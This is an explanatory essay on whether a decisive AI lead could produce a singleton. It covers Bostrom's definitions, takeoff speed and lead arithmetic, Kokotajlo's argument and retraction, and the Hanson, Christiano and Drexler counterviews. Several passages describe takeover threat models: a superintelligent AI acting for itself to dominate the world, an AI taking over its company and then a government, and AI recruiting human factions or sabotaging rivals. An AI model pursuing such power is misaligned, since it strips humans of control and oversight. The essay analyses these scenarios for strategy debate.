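# Could AI produce a singleton? Decisive leads, the Manhattan Project and unlimited military funding

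## What a singleton is, and what a decisive lead would require

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that no rival can threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Since the early 2000s, people have used it in debates about whether one country, company or machine could get far enough ahead in artificial intelligence to control the world, and whether a government could secure that position for itself by spending without limit.

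Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, attributes two powers to the agency at the top. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within reach. But many singletons could exist in the same universe, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

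A singleton could take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. In Bostrom's most unusual example, which has no ruler, some people adopt a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders do better by joining, so it spreads until everyone follows it. If the code is prescriptive enough to make world society act towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

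A singleton also need not be monolithic. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A machine at the top might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. A singleton might also obliterate civilization on coming to power, as the entry *Singleton* on the discussion site LessWrong points out. For Bostrom, all these singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but no one can count on the rest. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has a looser test, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like one coherent agent.

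Because the concept is so broad, it is a little too easy to say that AI could produce a singleton. A treaty signed by all the powers and monitored by AI might count. The contested case is the narrower one in which a single actor uses a technological lead to build a singleton, whether or not the others consent.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to a historical trend towards larger units of organization, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to, more recently, regional alliances and international bodies. He also argued that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would make central control easier, though he thought cryptography might make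 it harder. He expected support for a singleton to grow if coordination problems became more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

The remaining reason, which matters most for AI, is that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things with atomic precision) could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

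Of these reasons, only the argument from a technological lead bears directly on whether AI development itself would make one actor dominant. The trend is long, but the League and the UN, its most ambitious products, never had either of the two powers in Bostrom's definition. Because "eventually" sets no date, someone could also accept the trend in full and still expect the AI transition to leave several great powers standing, with a world state arriving by agreement centuries later.

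Bostrom did not treat a singleton as good or bad in itself. A well-designed one could end arms races, which are costly even when they never lead to war, and steer evolution away from dreadful outcomes. It could also prevent a scramble to colonize space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared, which the economist Robin Hanson's modelling predicts would happen without a singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton could protect against extreme inequality. The danger he has in mind is that a state, an elite or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it against everyone else. That might itself create a singleton, but he argues that one formed beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

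The main danger is that a bad singleton would bring down the whole civilization. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours provide a model for reformers. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no states outside it. Some singletons would also have high bureaucratic costs. Trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power could be disastrous even if the attempt failed. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent one could be costly too.

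### Terms for measuring a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Usage varies somewhat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few writers think AGI already exists.

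An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues explain that this loop could extend beyond software, since AI could also help design better chips and produce more of them. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, counted in chips or arithmetic operations.

People describe a lead in two ways that are easy to confuse. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is than the follower at the same moment. If both sides improve at the same steady exponential rate, the two are linked:

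capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. The advantage a lead gives therefore depends on how fast capability grows as well as how long the lead is. These figures are only illustrative, because AI capability has no agreed unit, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of it as imprecise and often inaccurate.

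Diffusion is the spread of a technology to rivals through publication, trade, copying, hiring or theft. It is the main reason a leader may lose its lead.

### From a capability gap to a decisive strategic advantage

A capability gap means being ahead, a decisive strategic advantage means being able to defeat everyone, and a singleton means ruling. It helps to keep these apart because people arguing about AI and world domination tend to move from one to the next as if they were the same.

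A capability gap is a lead in AI. A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for one actor to achieve complete world domination, whether or not it does so. The term and definition come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) repeats the definition. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), presents Bostrom's reasoning as two questions in sequence: whether a project would get such an advantage, and whether it would then use it to form a singleton.

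A gap gives this kind of advantage only if several other conditions hold. One is that a single actor controls the capability. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She thinks this is what usually happens with new technologies.

The gap also has to be larger for a smaller actor. In a guest contribution to the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion below it that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One reader objected that the team would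 not need half the economy if it could overpower the right part of it, such as the major armies. That is a fair point, but it assumes that the team could turn its productivity into force. A large state starts with far more than a billion dollars and would need a much smaller increase.

Turning capability into military force takes more than intelligence. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists critics' objections: a new weapon may need power, physical experiments and other slow inputs, armed forces then have to integrate it, and it may fail the first time it is used in earnest.

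An aspiring hegemon facing a nuclear-armed opponent must also overcome its second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out the assumptions behind this form of deterrence. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way that it cares about. The hegemon has to prevent at least one of these, for instance by killing the leadership, destroying every missile and submarine, or building a defence that stops whatever is left.

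This standard is demanding, and it changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Several states can already do catastrophic damage to any rival, but none can do so and remain safe from retaliation.

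Time also matters, because others can act while the leader is still building. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to succeed, since its own government could monitor it and step in. Other countries might threaten a single state with war, or cut off components essential for making chips, unless it shared its models. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop.

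### From the advantage to a singleton

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage still has to want to use it. The standard example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which may or may not have been such an advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes two proposals from the time. One was for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike and carry it out if necessary. The other was to use the bomb to bargain for a world authority with sole control of nuclear weapons. The United States tried a version of the second proposal in 1946, but Stalin refused.

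Bostrom explains the restraint partly by noting that states rarely risk everything they have for a chance of gaining more. Groups that seize power also have to fear splits in their own ranks, and bombing Soviet cities would have been appalling in human and moral terms. He doubts that these considerations would restrain a superintelligent AI acting on its own behalf, which could be a single agent with no factions and no aversion to risk. Human leaders might also be less restrained if the technology let them disarm every other country without killing anyone.

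*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes "plausible political will" in the concept, arguing that an option an actor would never take is no advantage. A bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might serve a terrorist group, but a democracy could not use it. The post is right that a weapon's strategic value depends on who holds it. Bostrom's separation of ability from will is still more useful, because an election or a coup can change an actor's will without changing its capability.

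The actor then has to keep its lead. The most direct way is to shut down every other AI programme by threat or force, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes as the last stage of the argument for AI dominance. A slower way is to outgrow everyone else without fighting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could do this by claiming unowned resources in the solar system, which include perhaps a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth.

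Neither method deals with domestic threats. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable at home, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers internal as well as foreign challengers. He thought a singleton might be permanently stable, but only if surveillance and other security technologies could prevent such challenges.

An actor could also suppress its rivals without being able to govern them. It could halt work at every foreign weapons laboratory and still have no workable way to collect taxes or settle border disputes abroad. It would then have the first of Bostrom's two powers but not the second. A singleton may let people run their own affairs, but it must be able to intervene effectively when it wants to.

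### Four positions

People in this debate take four positions, which overlap because some are forecasts and others are recommendations. The first is a forecast that a single project would pull ahead of all the others and could then take control, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Christiano defends the second, that AI will spread as earlier technologies did and power will stay divided. Advocates of a state-run project want a government to pool its country's leading AI resources and build superintelligence first. Their premise, which Leopold Aschenbrenner states in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), is that superintelligence will confer a decisive military advantage. Opponents of racing, including Rendall and colleagues, warn that a bid for dominance could fail, start a war or end with the AI itself in control.

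## The case that one project would pull ahead of all others

The forecast that one project could leave all the others behind grew out of an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

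Good (1962) had sketched the process a few years earlier. Engineers would start with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. With far more money they could build one with the potential of a human baby, and with slightly more than that, one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

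I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before the end of the twentieth century, but none was. More importantly for whether one project would pull ahead, he compared machines with people rather than with one another. If ten laboratories built such machines in the same month, all ten machines would surpass human intelligence, but none would necessarily be ahead of the others. Bostrom addressed this gap in *Superintelligence* by asking how long the intelligence explosion would last and how far apart the leading projects would be when it began.

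### Takeoff time against lead time

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to strong superintelligence the takeoff. He argues in chapter 5 that if it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. At speeds in between, either outcome is possible.

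To gauge how far apart projects tend to be, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. He judged these gaps longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

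Six examples of Cold War hardware are weak evidence for a forecast about software, and Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer parallel. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers working for the British government had secretly known them since the early 1970s, a lead of several years.

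Bostrom's most useful case is a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead, so the two projects overlap for half of it. Suppose each project takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, where the AI itself starts to contribute most of the work of improving it, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the follower has lost the race by that point, even though it has kept the same pace as the leader.

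He accepts that imitation normally helps followers, but suggests that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, like a racing cyclist who has dropped out of the slipstream. The leader could also plug leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI whose parts all shared its goals would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe, although competitors could still poach the people running the project.

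Bostrom also thinks a rival could need months to switch to a better approach, even if it were watching the leader closely. A reader of Grace's guide to the book asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't run it. Others answered that the code might be designed for different hardware, or that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing. These problems could cause some delay, but a stolen copy of a finished system could still erase most of a lead.

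### The arithmetic of a constant lag

For a lag that stays constant, the formula for the capability ratio gives these figures:

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a one-month lag | Ratio with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| six months | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| month | 2 | 8 |
| week | about 20 | about 8,000 |

Christiano estimates that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which is a little over 13 doublings. That would take about three months at one doubling a week, or more than six and a half years at one every six months. Fast growth also means that a leader who loses time loses much of its advantage. With weekly doubling, a leader whose three-month lead shrinks to one month goes from 8,000 times as capable as its rival to 20 times.

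Comparing projects by the ratio of their capabilities makes sense only if capability is a quantity that can be multiplied. A rate of output works better than a test score, which can't be used this way because a model that gets 80 per cent of the questions right is not twice as capable as one that gets 40 per cent. One such rate is the amount of research a project's AI systems complete in a month, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it. A ratio of 8 then means that one project does in a month what takes the other eight months.

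The follower also has to reach every level of capability exactly three months after the leader, and the leader's capability has to keep rising. If the leader reaches a limit, perhaps because it has no more chips, the follower reaches the same limit three months later and the ratio of their capabilities falls back to one. A leader that was 8,000 times as capable would have those three months to make its advantage permanent.

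Growth could also accelerate instead of doubling at a steady pace. Bostrom's chapter 4 offers a simple model of this:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. After that, the system adds its own growing effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover.

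If two identical projects followed this curve and stayed three months apart, the leader would be 1.1 times as capable as the follower when it reached the crossover, and about 120 times as capable once its capability had grown a thousandfold. Much of this widening gap comes from an assumption that the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. Bostrom presents the curve only as an illustration.

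### One project against the world

A project far ahead of its nearest rival may not be far ahead of the rest of the world combined, whose researchers vastly outnumber any one team. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the world is a weaker competitor than its size would imply. Most people are not scientists, most scientists are not working on the relevant problem, and none of them can copy their knowledge into a colleague's head.

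Yudkowsky pointed to a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of over 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky suspected that once all the wasted effort is subtracted, a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match humanity's useful effort on a problem such as designing better AI.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the World Team's online discussions during the game, as Yudkowsky admits in a footnote. More seriously, Yudkowsky compares an AI with human researchers, but rival projects with AI systems of their own could copy expertise between machines just as easily. His argument applies to a project that develops such an AI well before anyone else, so it cannot explain how the project got that lead.

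### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual takeoff

Christiano expected AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and people often cite him for the view that no single project could then dominate. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the forecast for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also thought that a project that kept its AI under control might choose not to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

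He began with military history, using the Elo ratings of chess, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of that 30-year lead is between three years and about four months.

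Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could pull ahead even when all the others together do more research. Each project produces innovations at its own rate, either publishes or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus whatever is public. Suppose 1,000 innovations are public, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of nine rivals has hoarded 50. The leader can use 1,100 and each rival only 1,050, even though the rivals together have made more than four times as many secret discoveries as the leader. If having more innovations also helps a project make new ones, the gap grows even faster.

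The project has to keep its hoard secret and survive without selling it. Kokotajlo saw no reason for spying and leaks to speed up 10 to 100 times, since the same kinds of people would be working in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The AI company DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of roughly a billion dollars a year, and he expected investors or governments to be at least as patient with a project that looked close to success.

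In the scenario he found plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, and some get huge investments or are taken over by governments that fund them almost without limit. A one-year lead narrows to six months, but he wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. His own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

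An obvious weakness of the toy model is that the rivals could pool their innovations, which in the example above would give them 1,450 to the leader's 1,100. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so a coalition would find sharing research harder than running a trade embargo. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project. That is true by definition, but a coalition containing most of the world's researchers is very different from one project pulling ahead of everyone else.

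### Objections in the comments

Christiano objected that a company that kept its inventions to itself would fall behind competitors that sold access to theirs and spent the money on inventing more. It would end up with less computing power and fewer inventions than they had, unless it was already a large share of the world economy.

Kokotajlo answered that investors could fund a project for several years. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted it. If AI were making the economy grow that fast, a tenth or more of world output might be going into AI research, more than even Google could spend without earning something back. But Wei Dai also suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI and keep the software secret, much as Google earns money from a search algorithm it does not publish.

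Kokotajlo accepted this and proposed a second solution, which matters more for a state with unlimited money. A government could tax the whole booming economy and put the revenue into one secret project. The project's funding would grow with the economy even though it supplied nothing to it. Christiano's objection is much weaker against such a project. He also granted, in a comment that *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes, that a great power might plausibly get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily. He mostly disputed that a company could do it.

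A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo had based his 30-year figure on the largest countries, which already made up a good part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double almost 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo said income was a poor measure, because Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with far less than that share of the region's wealth and people and ruled it three years later.

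Readers of Grace's guide had argued over the same conquest. Some stressed that a few hundred men had toppled an empire, and that Francisco Pizarro then did the same in Peru. Others credited disease, the capture of rulers and the many local rebels who joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo responded that an AI could recruit human factions too. It could, but if the Spaniards owed so much to allies and epidemics, their conquests are weaker evidence of what a technological lead can do by itself.

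Commenters also disputed his military examples. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, since Europe then could not produce enough for its tanks. Kokotajlo thought the Germans would conquer western Europe first and use its industry, but eventually conceded that he might be wrong. He had also cited the battleships that made whole fleets obsolete. Another commenter recalled that when a new type appeared, every country with the shipyards to build it switched over, and the race started over.

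### Kokotajlo changes his mind

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021 because of a mistake he had noticed himself, not because of any of these objections. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. Kokotajlo was right, on his own assumptions, that a tenfold speed-up would cut the lead needed for dominance from 30 years to three, but he missed that it would cut the actual lead by the same factor. He later thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning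 a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The lag stays fixed in one case, when every project keeps all its ideas to itself. The projects are then like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The one that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, while the distance between them grows. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The constant lag in the table above is therefore an assumption that fits only projects that generate nearly all their own progress.

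Kokotajlo gave no new figure to replace his 30 per cent. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a takeoff of this kind, and that such leads were fairly common in technology. He also thought that if one corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. He now imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

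One commenter asked whether dominance would depend on the lead in ideas, regardless of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". If it does, some of his original argument still holds, because a leader's hoard of ideas can keep growing while its lead in time shrinks.

### What a critic could deny

The argument assumes that capability doubles quickly, that rivals' lag behind the leader does not shrink much, that the leader can keep its secrets, and that capability converts into power.

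Soon after Bostrom's book came out, Grace argued in *Superintelligence 6* that his case for a faster takeoff was weak. She thought the stocks of spare hardware and ready-made data he relied on had probably been used up already, and would give only a one-time boost anyway. His remaining argument was that the effort going into the system could increase hugely, first from people and then from the system itself. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* goes further and calls Bostrom's arguments circular, because each is plausible only if one already assumes that some key part of the takeoff is fast.

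The charge of circularity is too strong, because an AI able to do AI research would add to the research effort whether or not takeoff was fast. But Bostrom could not show that improvement would stay easy enough for the added effort to produce rapid doubling, and he conceded that he could not rule out a slow takeoff. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that the fastest scenarios date from a time when many people expected AI to be explicitly programmed. Large language models need lengthy training, so the post estimates that takeoff would last months to years.

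Whether the lag lasts depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. This is why formal models of leads and evidence that AI speeds up AI research matter so much in this debate.

Secrecy has become more common among AI companies but not obviously more effective. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that most leading developers regularly published their latest work. He thought openness would make the race closer and a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits, although whoever originates an idea can keep a brief monopoly after publishing it, because copying takes time. Kokotajlo has since told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. His more recent policy plan, *AI 2040*, would abandon secrecy.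 According to Lawfare, the plan would have the United States and China be extremely transparent about their AI research to avoid a race.

The remaining premise is that more capability brings more power, but a large lead in research may bring only a small lead in production. Factories, power stations and armies have their own doubling times. If an AI-run industry doubled its output every year, a three-month lead would make it only 1.2 times as productive as its rival, however large the research gap. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find faster ways to build things, perhaps through designed proteins, and thought the total wait would seem short to outside observers. Otherwise, a leader far ahead in research but barely ahead in production would need weapons that require little manufacturing. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a cyberweapon requires only a computer,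 whereas a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

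## The case that power would stay divided

Most people who expect power to stay divided also expect AI to be extremely powerful, but they doubt that one project could hold most of that power while everyone else fell far behind. The economist Robin Hanson has defended this view since at least 2008. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post arguing against him, quotes his forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, could double every few months sometime in the next few centuries. He expects that growth to come from the economy as a whole, because a single innovation is usually tiny by comparison.

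### Many small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

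The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen where computing was going long before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

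Yudkowsky thought an AI's output would feed into the next round of work faster than Engelbart's did. This answers the Engelbart example well, because a better mouse saves a researcher some time, but the researcher still has to do the thinking, which a self-improving AI would do for itself. The argument is less convincing against the point about small insights, since even a very fast researcher has to find them all, and many turn up only when people use the product.

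Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor leads the rest. Gaps tend to be wide when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They tend to be narrow when information leaks, competitors share standards, firms need inputs from one another, or society stops anyone from winning too much. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

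He similarly argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that stay secret inside one project for a long time are each rare, so a technology with all three properties should be rarer still. But these properties may not be independent. If an AI could improve itself, that ability might make its progress both sudden and broad.

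Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most sharply about copying. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems with different designs could not easily trade what they had learned, because each would effectively store it in a different language. Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in a confusing variety of designs and then converges on one. After that, he argued, groups that share standards can build on one another's improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them.

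They also disagreed about how much an AI would have to grow. Hanson thought that an AI starting tiny would have to increase its capacity to get things done by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world, and he found it incredible that this could happen in a week. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI developed nanotechnology. That is about 7 to 20 doublings, which is still a lot for one project to achieve alone but far less than the growth Hanson was disputing.

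### A faster industrial revolution

Christiano forecast an Industrial Revolution 10 to 100 times faster than the first, which would fit a century of change into one to ten years. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than anything in economic history.

He expects power to stay divided because, before anyone builds an AI that could outcompete today's world, others will have built slightly worse ones and put them to work. The leader would then face companies and governments that already had powerful AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the result as ordinary political and economic competition with no real centre of control, apart from a few big actors such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies.

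That exception matters because those actors are the most likely to attempt a singleton. The original Industrial Revolution is also a mixed precedent. Britain's technology spread to Germany, the United States and Japan, so no country ruled the world, but the industrial powers conquered much of the territory that had not industrialized. A faster industrial revolution could keep power divided among three or four states and still be disastrous for other countries.

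### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of specialized services, which he called comprehensive AI services. One service might interpret requests, another suggest ways to carry them out and a third monitor the results. Hanson discusses the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019).

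A collection of AI services could still improve itself rapidly, because developing and testing new AI would also be services. But doing a task would be separate from learning how to do it, and different firms could supply the two. No single system would need the broad goals and abilities required for a takeover. For example, if people wanted a cure for cancer, they would break the problem into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was safe.

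Peter McCluskey, one of the critics Hanson quotes, worried that this checking could take from hours to months, which would give people a reason to use a single agent instead. Rohin Shah argued that in deep learning, a system trained to do a whole task usually beats one that people assemble from parts. He expected the services to come first and a unified agent to outperform them later at most tasks.

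Hanson compared these worries with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. Economists have since studied when a firm does better to make something itself than to buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work needs tight coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. This is a useful way to think about AI, but it doesn't settle the matter in Drexler's favour, because his critics expect AI to need that kind of tight coordination.

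Drexler's picture is a better argument against rule by an AI than against rule by a state. A government could own or seize all the services and direct them towards one goal, as it already does with the thousands of separate suppliers behind an army.

### The balancing coalition

Even if one actor got ahead, the others could combine against it. The premise is that followers would be only slightly weaker than the leader, so a few of them together would outweigh it. Each follower would also have a reason to join, because a leader that defeated the others could then dictate terms to everyone.

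How many followers it would take depends on the capability ratio. If they are all equally capable, and their strengths can be added together, a coalition outweighs the leader when

number of followers × share of their strength that survives pooling > capability ratio

With a constant three-month lag, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Capability ratio | Followers needed with perfect pooling | Followers needed if half their strength is lost |
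|---|---|---|---|
| six months | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| month | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| week | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | about 16,000 |

The argument therefore works well if growth is slow but fails completely if it is very fast. The last column matters because coalition members duplicate work and keep secrets and, as Kokotajlo argued, may find it harder to share research than to coordinate an embargo.

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but its chips belong to several competing companies, so no single actor controls them all. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used for AI, at about 75 per cent as of May 2025. China had 15 per cent. A coalition of every country except the United States would have had about a third as much as the United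 States.

However, a coalition may not need to match the leader to prevent a singleton. It only has to make conquest impossible or too damaging to the leader, and nuclear weapons or control of an essential part of the chip supply chain might be enough. Segal notes that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers hope to gain an advantage in at least one of the things AI depends on, such as chips, energy or talent.

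Followers might also prefer to side with the leader. Suppose the leader is 1.4 times as strong as each of two followers. Together the followers are stronger than the leader, but if either joins the leader, the other faces an alliance 2.4 times its own strength. The leader needs to win over only one, and each follower knows that the first to switch will probably get better terms. Hanson's list includes deals of this kind, in which competitors own large shares in one another and so may mind less if someone else wins.

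A follower that switches sides does not by itself create a singleton. As long as the leader needs the follower, the follower can threaten to leave, so power remains divided. But the leader could use the alliance to gain time until it is strong enough to need no one. A far-sighted follower would refuse the alliance for that reason, but a government that expects to lose anyway might accept.

The coalition also has to form in time. In the 2008 debate, Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Delay is a problem even without secrecy. In Bostrom's illustrative curve, a leader with a three-month lead goes from 1.1 times to about 120 times as capable as its rival in 18 months. Two followers could outweigh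 it at the start of that period, but even a hundred could not by the end, so a coalition that spent those months negotiating would form too late.

### Getting from capability to power

A leader also has to put its AI to use, which could take much longer than building it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) likened AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a superintelligent species. They argued that where safety matters, the use of a new technology lags decades behind its invention.

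Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would reduce any leader's advantage.

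They accept that AI might automate AI research, and they plan to look for early signs of it. They see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended research and other open-ended tasks. In their first tests of such research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, which is evidence against full automation so far. But much of AI research is easy to check, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes a model more accurate or cheaper to run. Automating that part alone could speed up progress a lot.

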